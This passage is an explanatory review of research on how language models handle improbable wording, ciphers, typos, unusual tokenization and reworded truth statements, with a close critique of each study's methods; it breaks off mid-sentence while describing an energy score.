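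This test covered 36 models. Almost all models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance (50 percent), regardless of how much text they were trained on. Several larger ones scored above 90 percent. All the models trained on about as much text as a child encounters failed, but such models are usually small, so their size may explain the failures as much as their training data does.

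Even very small models did well on form. For example, they identified "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" as odd, because "let alone" normally needs a negative. In Pythia-12B, accuracy on form peaked early in training, long before accuracy on meaning rose above chance. Accuracy on meaning tended to improve at the same time as the model's knowledge of physical relations, with a moderate correlation of 0.48 between the gains.

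A model could still pass the test of meaning by giving more weight to what it had already learned about rocks. Scivetti and colleagues so reversed the sentence to "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. Pythia-12B usually shifted towards this absurd conclusion, which is good evidence that it had learned what "let alone" means, though its accuracy was somewhat lower than on the sensible sentences. Two smaller models depended more on plausibility.

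The difference between form and meaning complicates the comparison with "a beautiful five days". By Misra and Mahowald's count, that construction is five to nine times as common in their training text as "let alone" is in the Pile and the Olmo 3 text. Their networks may have learned the construction's word order without learning its meaning, as the small models in Scivetti and colleagues' study did with "let alone".

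### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Familiar structures can also cause errors if a model has learned to associate them with a particular subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence pattern by its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If nearly all training questions with one pattern are about geography, a model might give a geographical answer whenever that pattern appears.

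To test this, they further trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples, using a separate pattern for each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre. They then asked for the same facts using either the usual pattern or one from another subject, and altered the wording in several ways. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Its examples illustrate each change but are not the actual prompts.

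| Wording | Example | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Where is Paris located? | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91% | 43% |
| Words that change the meaning | Where is Paris undefined? | 90% | 49% |
| Random words of the same type | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 75% | 63% |

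Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the pattern, sometimes at the expense of meaning. The third row supports this, since accuracy barely changed when the prompt stopped making sense. But the pattern alone was not enough, because accuracy fell to 22 percent with random words in the same sequence of parts of speech.

The fall from 92 to 51 percent is also hard to interpret, because the real prompts were deliberately vague. In one pattern, the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the answer. Paris has a fundamental association with both France and the Louvre. During training, the pattern was one of the few clues to the kind of answer the researchers wanted. When they paired Paris with the pattern for genres, "France" was no longer clearly the right answer, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable guesses.

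A second experiment used existing models and ordinary tasks, including deciding whether a tweet is positive or negative. On that task, when words were replaced with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B was 85 percent accurate with sentence patterns that Shaib and colleagues classed as belonging to the subject, and 48 percent accurate with other patterns. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69 to 36 percent, while Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 33 percent. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had been trained on the tasks. They did not test any reasoning models.

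A more serious problem is how they classified the patterns. They counted a pattern as belonging to the subject if the model answered an example correctly with that pattern, and as foreign if the model answered incorrectly. They then changed a few words and tested the model again. A model will usually do better on the prompts it has just answered correctly, whether or not it associates patterns with subjects. Some of the samples also look very small. GPT-4o-mini's scores on the tweets are all multiples of an eighth or a ninth, so each may be based on as few as eight or nine cases. A fairer test would classify patterns by how often they occur with each subject in the training data, which is possible for OLMo-2 because its data is public.

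## Task accuracy when the wording, spelling or answer is improbable

When a model decodes a simple cipher, sorts words, counts letters or multiplies numbers, a rule determines the correct answer, however odd the input is. A model that does worse at these tasks when the text is uncommon is therefore brittle.

### Why a common answer has an advantage

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this kind of brittleness from the fact that models learn by predicting the next word of internet text (autoregression). They reasoned that a model trained this way would still favour probable text when people used it for other tasks. They expected accuracy to depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct answer is and, to a lesser degree, how probable the input is.

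Their argument about answers uses Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of each candidate answer into two factors:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the input if that answer were correct. The second, called the prior, is the probability of the answer before seeing the input. The full rule also divides by the probability of the input, but that is the same for every candidate answer, so it does not affect their ranking.

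The rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so "come" becomes "pbzr" and "code" becomes "pbqr". A decoder that has fully learned the cipher can ignore the prior probability of each word, because "pbqr" cannot stand for "come". A network that has learned the cipher imperfectly still gives "come" some probability when it reads "pbqr".

Suppose the correct decoding is "Well, if they don't code, so be it". The network computes that the cipher text is 100 times as likely under this sentence as under the same sentence with "come", but the version with "come" is 1,000 times as common. The network therefore favours the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. With a more accurate model of the cipher, one that favoured "code" by 10,000 to 1, it would favour the correct sentence by 10 to 1. If the message had contained "come", its higher frequency alone would have been enough for the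 network to decode it correctly.

Relying on the prior is reasonable when a model is uncertain about a letter, because people mostly encode ordinary sentences, so a common word is a good guess. The fault is the uncertainty itself, since the rule determines every letter. McCoy and colleagues expect networks to make the same errors as a system that calculates the two factors separately, but they do not claim that networks work this way.

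The reasons for the other two predictions were simpler. A model sees more examples of common tasks in training, so it should do better at them. A rare input should matter only when the task requires something the model had to learn about that input, such as how a certain word is written in rot-13.

### Eleven tasks on GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, mostly without asking them to reason step by step. For several tasks, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words in each sentence to make a less probable version ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled that version to make an even less probable one ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the most and least probable versions.

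| What varies | Task | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decode rot-13 | ordinary sentence, 51% | shuffled words, 13% |
| Answer | Reverse a list of words | ordinary sentence, 97% | shuffled words, 53% |
| Answer | Decode Pig Latin | ordinary sentence, 83% | shuffled words, 28% |
| Answer | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | ordinary sentence, 83% | shuffled words, 2% |
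| Answer | Join the first letters of seven words | common word, 76% | rare word, 67% |
| Task | Decode a shift cipher | shift of 3, 76% | shift of 2, 2% |
| Task | Join one letter from each word | first letters, 76% | second letters, 3% |
| Task | Apply a formula | multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Task | Sort words | alphabetical order, 80% | reverse order, 32% |
| Input | Encode in rot-13 | ordinary sentence, 21% | shuffled words, 11% |

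Some of the rare tasks may also be harder. For example, second letters could be harder to pick out than first letters for a network that reads tokens of several letters. The ciphers make a better comparison, because GPT-4 scored 82 percent with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, and a difference in difficulty would not explain why it almost always fails with a shift of 2. Sorting numbers serves as a control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 percent on them. The common formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and GPT-4 did better when the prompt mentioned this.

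Frequency does not perfectly predict accuracy. Rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, is by far the most common shift cipher in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of documents from the text they searched.

The high scores on ordinary sentences probably overstate how well GPT-4 followed the rules. When an ordinary sentence has its articles out of place, a model can get the right answer by ignoring the instruction and writing the fluent version. This doesn't work with shuffled words, so the 2 percent score on them may be closer to GPT-4's real ability to swap articles.

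GPT-4's accuracy at counting also varies with the answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when there were 30 but only 17 percent of the time when there were 29. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 answered 30 for a list of 29 letters. A model that tends to answer 30 for any list of about that length will usually be right when there are 30 letters, even if it hasn't counted them.

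In a more direct test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, encoded the altered sentences and asked the models to decode them. Both models wrote the plausible word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 decoded "collaborate with otters" as "collaborate with others" and "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility".

Under the Bayesian argument, the prior should also dominate when a model has learned little about the cipher. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous lines unrelated to the message, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Its answers averaged 68 single-letter edits from the correct ones, compared with 3 for rot-13.

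Other errors need a different explanation. GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a rarer word that it probably picked up from the instructions. When the first letters of a list spelled "UNCLEAR", it wrote "UNCLERA", which is not a word.

Improbable inputs reduced accuracy less than improbable outputs did, as predicted. They had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4 in the reversal, Pig Latin and acronym tasks, and their effects on counting were small and inconsistent. Results on rot-13 also support the prediction. Encoding and decoding are the same operation, because shifting a letter by 13 twice returns the original letter, but GPT-4 scored 51 percent when the output was an ordinary sentence and 21 percent when it was cipher text. The input had a large effect only when the task was to give public figures' birthdays, which can't be worked out by a rule and must be learned in training.

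McCoy and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step about the ciphers. This improved decoding accuracy, but the models still did better on common shifts and probable sentences.

### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was one of the first models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of the tests on o1's preview version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). Accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. o1 made about 84 percent fewer errors than GPT-4 had the year before on probable sentences, but only 39 percent fewer on improbable ones.

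o1's weakness on rare tasks became apparent only when McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In the original tests, it scored 100 percent at joining the first letters of words and 99.9 percent at joining the second letters, scores too high to reveal a difference. In the harder tests, it sorted words that all began with "i" more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded shift ciphers of 13 and 12 about equally well when the message was probable, but did worse with 12, the rarer shift, when the message was improbable.

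OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports its length in tokens. The model used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, even though its scores on the two tasks were nearly identical. It also tended to use more tokens on problems with improbable answers.

In terms of Bayes' rule, working through a message letter by letter strengthens the evidence from the cipher, so a low prior probability for the answer matters less. The prior still has an effect because the model writes both its reasoning and its answer by predicting tokens. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may also be biased towards lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. They propose passing such problems to ordinary program code, whose output does not depend on how common a sentence is.

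### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a comparable test of the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest later experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model without o1's reasoning training. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave it 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words, and asked it to encode or decode each with several shifts. The table shows the share it got exactly right.

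| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode to English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decode to nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encode nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorized the encoded forms of some English words. This could explain the perfect score with a shift of 3, which many web pages use as an example because Julius Caesar did. It explains the large gaps at shifts of 6 and 9 less well, because words encoded with those shifts are rare online. A preference for real words would produce a gap at every shift. That preference could also explain the low scores for encoding, where the correct output is always gibberish, but so could the fact that GPT-4o wrote out the letter substitutions only when decoding.

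Musawi and Lu's error counts are further evidence that GPT-4o has a prior favoring probable text. When they had it encode and decode text with a shift cipher of 9 and give only the final text, it got almost nothing exactly right. Its character error rate, averaged over encoding and decoding, was 56 percent for English words and 50 percent for nonsense. English had become a slight disadvantage, as one would expect if a model that barely knows the cipher writes fluent but unrelated words.

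Two other studies measure accuracy on similar tasks without varying the probability of the answer. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, showed models three encoded messages with their solutions and asked them to decode a new one. On rot-13, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 60 and 73 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored 83 percent. The messages contained details such as names and passport numbers, and one wrong character counted as failure. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models counted letters correctly 80.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 percent with a high level of reasoning. Those percentages come from repeating five questions 600 times each.

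The counting result shows that reasoning can nearly eliminate errors on an easy task, but it is poor evidence that models are no longer biased towards common answers. o1's bias towards common tasks also disappeared when its accuracy was nearly perfect, then returned when the problems got harder.

### The wording of the request

The wording of a prompt can change a model's accuracy on the same task. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) asked OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model, to sort news articles by topic. It was 41 percent accurate when the prompt was "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71 percent accurate when it was "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Gonen and colleagues proposed that prompts work better when the model assigns their wording a higher probability.

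To test this, they wrote a few prompts for each task and expanded them to about 100 or more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and translating them into other languages and back. They attached each of a task's prompts to the same 1,000 examples, so that differences in perplexity came from the prompts, and averaged the model's perplexity on the combined text without the answer.

The table gives the correlation between perplexity and accuracy for OPT and for Bloom, a multilingual model of similar size. A negative correlation supports the hypothesis. The "gain" columns give the average accuracy of the three prompts with the lowest perplexity minus that of the handwritten prompts, in percentage points.

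| Task | OPT correlation | OPT gain | Bloom correlation | Bloom gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | −0.04 | 3.1 | −0.25 | 3.6 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | 10.2 | −0.59 | 10.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | 6.5 | −0.44 | −12.5 |
| Is the film review positive? | 0.14 | 1.4 | −0.08 | 2.5 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −5.7 | −0.35 | 1.0 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −1.1 | −0.48 | 3.6 |
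| Is the tweet offensive? | 0.18 | −2.3 | −0.20 | 7.8 |

Twelve of the fourteen correlations between prompt perplexity and accuracy are negative, so familiar wording tends to go with higher accuracy. But the strength of the relationship varies greatly. Perplexity accounts for about 59 percent of the variation in OPT's accuracy between prompts on AG News, but only about 4 percent on Newspop.

Choosing prompts for their low perplexity is also unreliable. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, but OPT's average gain would have been only about 0.3 points without the Newspop dataset. On AG News, it lowered Bloom's accuracy by 12.5 points, even though lower perplexity generally went with higher accuracy on that dataset.

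These correlations do not show that familiarity causes the better results. In a separate test on translating single words, prompts that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and worked better, perhaps because the marks made it clear that the next token should begin a single word. For OPT, the correlations ranged from −0.44 to −0.48 across all prompts but from −0.28 to −0.38 among prompts with quotation marks, so part of the relationship came from the punctuation. Gonen and colleagues also tested only sensible English prompts on models with little training in following instructions, so their results may not hold for today's chat models.

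### Odd spelling

A model can recognize oddly written text and still do worse on the task. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same multiplication problems with the numbers written in four formats. It solved 46 percent with digits, 39 percent with lowercase words, 35 percent with words in capitals and 17 percent with words in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Only the alternating capitals made a statistically significant difference.

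GPT-4 seems to have identified both numbers correctly and then made an arithmetic error, because its answer was close. With alternating capitals, it gave the product of 285 and 796 as 226,960 instead of 226,860. It could also spell reliably, and correctly spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 single-token words. The unusual format apparently interfered with the calculation, perhaps because its training data rarely used numbers written that way in arithmetic.

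Older networks had trouble with much milder distortions. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) tested translation systems on text with typing errors, swapped letters and scrambled words. Even the systems that processed text letter by letter failed on moderately noisy sentences that people could easily read. Training on noisy text helped, mainly with the kinds of noise it included.

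Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, found that GPT-4 could restore sentences in which every word's letters were in random order. It removed 95 percent of the difference between the scrambled and original text, measured in single-letter edits. This looks inconsistent with its 13 percent accuracy on improbable rot-13 messages, since both tasks start from strings that rarely occur in ordinary text.

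A preference for common sentences helps a model unscramble words, although it leads to the wrong answer when the task is to decode an improbable cipher message. In "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", the words "now" and "own" have the same three letters. Once they are scrambled, only the context can show which is which, and the more probable sentence is the correct one. Scrambling should therefore do much more harm when the original sentence is improbable, or when it contains a password or an unfamiliar name that a model cannot infer from context.

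Typos can also cause damage inside a model that a correct answer conceals, as in Haller and colleagues' tests with true and false statements.

### Unusual and untrained tokens

Changing a word's spelling usually changes its tokens too. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the text the same and splitting it into different tokens. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, normally splits a given string the same way every time, so "samovar" might always become "sam", "ov" and "ar". The vocabulary would also allow "s", "amo" and "var", or seven single letters, but the model would almost never have seen those splits in training.

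Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested models on 20 benchmarks with the text split into tokens in unusual ways. The most robust instruction-trained model kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8 percent when every character was a separate token. At the latter rate, a normal score of 70 percent would fall to about 64 percent. Models lost more performance when the splits were further from the usual ones, and stronger models generally lost less.

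Some unusual ways of splitting text into tokens improved results. Single-character tokens helped with tasks that manipulate letters, and grouping digits in threes from the right helped with arithmetic on large numbers. Normal tokenization can hide information that these tasks need, so the familiar form of an input is not always the easiest for a model to use.

The models handled unfamiliar sequences because they had learned useful vectors for the single letters and short fragments in them, which occur throughout the training text. Some tokens lack useful vectors because they are too rare in that text. Developers often build a tokenizer's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string that is common in the first can get its own token but hardly ever appear in the second. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single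 token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's earlier models. Those models gave unrelated or bizarre answers when users asked them to repeat it.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic method for finding under-trained tokens. Training leaves the vectors of unused tokens with recognizable features, so they searched for other tokens with similar vectors and then checked whether the model could repeat them. They found under-trained tokens in many models.

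A model can copy a token only if it can identify it, even when the task is as simple as repeating a word and the context makes the task clear. Training has given the model almost no information about the token "SolidGoldMagikarp". Splitting the word into ordinary pieces such as "Solid" and "Gold" should largely solve the problem, because the model has learned how to process those pieces.

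## What happens inside the network on unfamiliar input

A language model has to predict the next word even after an unlikely opening such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". The behaviour of a model based on word counts is predictable here, because it backs off to a shorter context by a rule its designer chose. Neural networks have no such rule written into them, but Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, tested whether they behave as if they did.

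### Predictions after a word that does not fit

Bau and Andreas split the context into the last word and everything before it, then compared networks with two idealised predictors. The local predictor uses only the last word, as a bigram model does. After "ate", it expects words such as "lunch". The global predictor ignores the last word. It considers every word v that could have stood in that position and averages the predictions that would have followed:

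global(x) = Σ p(v | earlier words) × p(x | earlier words, v)

Likely words after "After we ate the pizza, the pizza" include "was" and "got", so the global predictor might expect "cold".

A network could also mix the two predictions, either by averaging them or by multiplying them:

linear mix = λ × local + (1 − λ) × global

log-linear mix = global^a × local^b / Z

The weights λ, a and b lie between 0 and 1, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table gives an invented worked example in which "cold" and "lunch" are the only possible next words.

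| Predictor | "cold" | "lunch" |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Local | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Linear mix, λ = 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Log-linear mix, a = b = 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Log-linear mix, a = b = 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

For the log-linear mix with both exponents at 1, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.31 and 0.69. The linear and log-linear mixes differ most when one predictor gives a word a probability of 0. If the global predictor gives a word 0.5 and the local predictor gives it 0, an equal linear mix gives it 0.25 and a log-linear mix gives it 0. A word therefore needs to fit only one part of the context under the linear mix, but both parts under the log-linear mix.

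Multiplying is a reasonable strategy. If the last word and the earlier words were independent clues to the next word, Bayes' rule would multiply the two probabilities and divide by the next word's overall frequency. The log-linear mix with exponents of 1 leaves out only the division, so it gives common words too much probability.

Bau and Andreas first tested the predictors on artificial languages, each generated by a machine that moves between eight states. The machine emits one of 128 symbols at each step, and its current state determines which symbols are possible. They trained recurrent networks and transformers on 128,000 sequences, then gave them new sequences that ended in an impossible symbol. They also trained networks on English, Finnish and Mandarin, using only 20,000 sentences for English. To create surprising contexts, they cut sentences off at random points and added one of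 the 198 most common tokens if the network gave it a probability below 1/198.

Each predictor's score, from 0 to 1, is how much its probabilities overlap with the network's. If a network gave "cold" a probability of 0.40 and "lunch" 0.60, the global predictor in the table would score 0.60, the local one 0.70 and the linear mix 0.95.

The local predictor matched the networks better in the artificial languages and English, and the global one did better in Finnish and Mandarin. Grammar does not obviously explain this split, because Finnish has free word order and many word endings, while Mandarin has rigid word order and almost no word endings. The method may partly explain it. The local predictor for the natural languages came from bigram counts, which are unreliable in small collections of text, while the global one came from a second trained network.

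Mixing the two predictors often matched a network much better than either did alone, and the log-linear mix did slightly better than the linear one. In English, the best log-linear mix weighted them about equally. In several cases, a mix matched a network almost as well as another network trained on the same data did. Bau and Andreas chose the weights using the test contexts themselves, which favours the mixes, but probably not by much because there were only one or two numbers to adjust.

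Many of the natural-language contexts may not have been very strange, because even ordinary word pairs can have a probability below 1/198 (about 0.005). In Jurafsky and Martin's restaurant questions, for example, "english" had a probability of only 0.0011 after "want". The artificial languages provide a cleaner test because the last symbol was impossible.

When Bau and Andreas replaced some input words with random ones during training, the networks' predictions moved slightly towards the global predictor's. When they instead used dropout, which sets random parts of the network's record of the context to zero, the predictions moved slightly towards the local predictor's. This would make sense if networks learn to rely less on whichever source of information is unreliable. But in the natural languages, random words also made the networks behave more like a predictor that uses only word frequencies,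 so the networks may just have used less of the context overall.

Bau and Andreas also prove that a simpler kind of model should behave like the log-linear mix. For each candidate word, this model adds one score for the earlier words, one for the last word and one for their combination, then exponentiates the total. If the combination never occurred in training, its score stays at zero and only the other two count. Adding scores before exponentiating has the same effect as multiplying probabilities.

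The proof limits the model's distance from the mix to e^(4ε/r) − 1, where ε measures how much the predictions change when the model uses only one part of the context, and r is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. If both are 0.1, the limit is about 54, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Bau and Andreas acknowledge this weakness. They also acknowledge that real networks may not represent context so simply.

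The experiments show that small networks respond to odd contexts in an orderly way, but not that their predictions are good. One of the paper's examples is a misprint from the *New York Times* homepage, "The pandemic won't end children can". A reader would guess that a word such as "until" is missing and read on as if it were there. Neither predictor does this, alone or mixed with the other. Large models can probably make such repairs, since GPT-4 could restore sentences in which every word was scrambled. A mix of two simple predictors may therefore describe large models less well than it describes networks with one to four layers.

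### Telling true statements from false ones

A network's activations contain information that its predictions do not reveal. Haller and colleagues examined whether activations still distinguish true statements from false ones after superficial changes to the text. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Their main tool was a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The model processes a statement, and the probe receives the activations at the last token and learns to label the statement true or false. One version was linear, which means that it calculated a weighted sum of the activations, and another was a small neural network. A third method, called P(True), used the model's output instead. It showed the model six solved examples, asked whether a new statement was (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and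 calculated

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.3 and "B" 0.1, P(True) is 0.75.

Haller and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, all three methods reached at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. On three sets of question-and-answer pairs, including MMLU, the small neural network started with a lower AUC that was still well above chance.

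They then altered the statements by changing one to five characters, inserting stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have." For each alteration, they trained new probes on altered statements and tested them on other statements altered in the same way, so a low score can't be explained just by a probe failing to transfer from clean text.

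Separability generally fell as the statements got further from the training data, as measured by average perplexity. The table shows this pattern for Llama 3.1 8B on the simple statements.

| Alteration | Perplexity | Separability of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, punctuation or Yoda word order | rises | falls roughly in proportion |
| Translation | hardly changes | falls sharply |
| Negation | hardly changes | hardly changes |

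Translation shows that perplexity can fail to reflect an important change. Negation affects the output more than the activations. P(True) fell noticeably on negated statements, although the model's activations apparently still distinguished the true ones from the false ones. The model seems to have used this information less well when answering.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is brittle, not just their ability to use it. The retrained probes support this, but some of the decline may have other causes. Five wrong characters can make a short statement ambiguous. If a typo turns "Lima" into "Lime", even a perfect reader has less information, so part of the loss is unavoidable. Machine translation can also introduce mistakes.

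The choice of layer also puts the altered statements at a disadvantage. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and Haller and colleagues chose the layer whose activations best separated the original statements and used it for the altered versions too. If noisy text takes more processing to interpret, the information might appear in a later layer. Testing every layer on each altered set would show whether the information had disappeared or moved to another layer.

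### Model size and subject matter

Haller and colleagues summarise each decline by a slope, the change in AUC as perplexity rises. They call the slopes standardised but do not say what they standardised. Several slopes are below −1, and one is −5.30. This would be impossible if they had rescaled both variables in the usual way within each regression, because each slope would then equal the correlation. The slopes also differ between passages, so only their direction and rough order are informative.

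By this measure, larger models are not consistently more robust. With the small neural network as the probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama declined most steeply of all ten models on every dataset. With P(True), it declined less steeply than the 8-billion-parameter Llama on three of the four datasets. The larger of two OLMo-2 models also declined less steeply than the smaller on three of the four, even with the neural-network probe.

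The steep decline of the 70-billion-parameter model could be partly due to its lower perplexity, because the same loss of separability looks steeper when perplexity rises less. But P(True) showed no such decline over the same perplexity values, so perplexity can't be the whole explanation. The choice of layers may matter more. For most models, Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from the end and the last. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 32 layers, these cover the second half of the network. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, so they skipped more than 40 layers in its middle and later parts, which could hold the more robust information.

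The flattest slopes are not good evidence of robustness either. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from the size comparison because its AUC was only 0.59 on the original statements, which left little room for a decline. The smaller Gemma model looks the most robust of the ten because its slopes with the linear probe are exactly zero on all four datasets, with no measurable error. The slopes are probably zero because the probe never learned to separate the statements.

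The same problem affects the comparison between topics. Haller and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on all 57 MMLU topics and found that activations were no more robust on topics with lower perplexity. They take low perplexity as a sign that the training data covers a topic well, and infer that more text on a topic alone does little for robustness. The table shows the three topics with the flattest declines and the five with the steepest.

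| Topic | AUC on original text | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flattest declines* | | | |
| Virology | 0.59 | 15.2 | 22 |
| College mathematics | 0.52 | 6.5 | 38 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.64 | 19.3 | 19 |
| *Steepest declines* | | | |
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | 5.0 | 111 |
| High school world history | 0.83 | 8.5 | 238 |
| High school European history | 0.83 | 8.3 | 247 |
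| High school US history | 0.81 | 6.3 | 215 |
| Professional law | 0.68 | 6.1 | 157 |

The topics with the flattest declines started close to chance, so their AUC had little room to fall. The five topics with the steepest declines also have the longest questions. Long passages tend to have low average perplexity because the later words have more context, so a low value may reflect length rather than plentiful training text. Five typos also barely change the average perplexity of a long passage, which makes any loss of AUC look steep. Haller and colleagues noted that especially long questions were associated with steeper declines but did not adjust for length. Their data are therefore weak evidence that more text on a topic would not help.

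On MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, AUC was higher than on the full MMLU set, but it declined at about the same rate or slightly faster as the wording changed. So even when a model answers the standard wording correctly, its activations may become less informative when the question is reworded.

### What a truth probe detects

A probe that works on one wording may fail on another even if the model's knowledge is intact. In an extreme example, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a linear probe for honesty on models that had been further trained on wrong answers. The probe had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the AUC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. The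 probe had presumably learned something specific to the original wording. Unlike the probes of Haller and colleagues, it was not trained on the reworded questions, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the models still held the information.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much better transfer. A probe trained on original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it had not seen, a decline of 7.2 percent. But the rewording only added openings such as "Simply put" to the answers, so this was a much easier test than synonyms or back-translation.

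Truth probes may also detect something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) finds that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. False answers that come from a misleading learned association produce activations much like those of correct answers. False answers with no basis in stored knowledge are easier to detect. If truth probes rely on signs of recall, typos could lower the probes' scores by making a name harder to recognize, without changing any separate representation of truth.

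### Counting features in a model that has never seen a typo

Each of these probes tests for one property chosen in advance. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tried to measure how unusual a model's activations are as a whole. To be confident that typos would be new to the model, they trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They assumed these stories contain essentially no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word was split into tokens.

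They analysed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature is a fixed direction, and its strength can be zero or positive. The autoencoder learns by minimising

squared error + λ × total strength of the features

The squared error measures the difference between the original vector and the one rebuilt from the features. The second term penalises using many strong features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

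Suppose the autoencoder has three features, A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0.6, 0.8, 0). It can reconstruct the activation (3, 4, 0) exactly using only C, at strength 5. If a typo changes the activation to (4, 4, 1), the autoencoder can use C at strength 5 and A at strength 1, which gives (4, 4, 0). It now needs two features instead of one, and still has a squared error of 1 because all three features have 0 in the third position.

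Suresh and colleagues put a single typo into a growing share of the words in 50 stories. They swapped neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or changed capitalisation. The number of different features active in a story rose almost linearly with the share of words changed. In the sixth layer, stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30 percent more features than clean text.

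They describe the extra features as "spurious" concepts that the model infers from unfamiliar input. The increase is real, but it doesn't establish that the extra features are spurious. The autoencoder had learned only from clean stories, so it may describe unfamiliar activations inefficiently and need more features to do it. Text with typos also contains more varied letter sequences, and some of the extra features might correctly represent them. Repeating the experiment with an autoencoder trained on both clean and misspelled text would help separate these explanations.

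Suresh and colleagues combine the error and the features into one number, the energy score:

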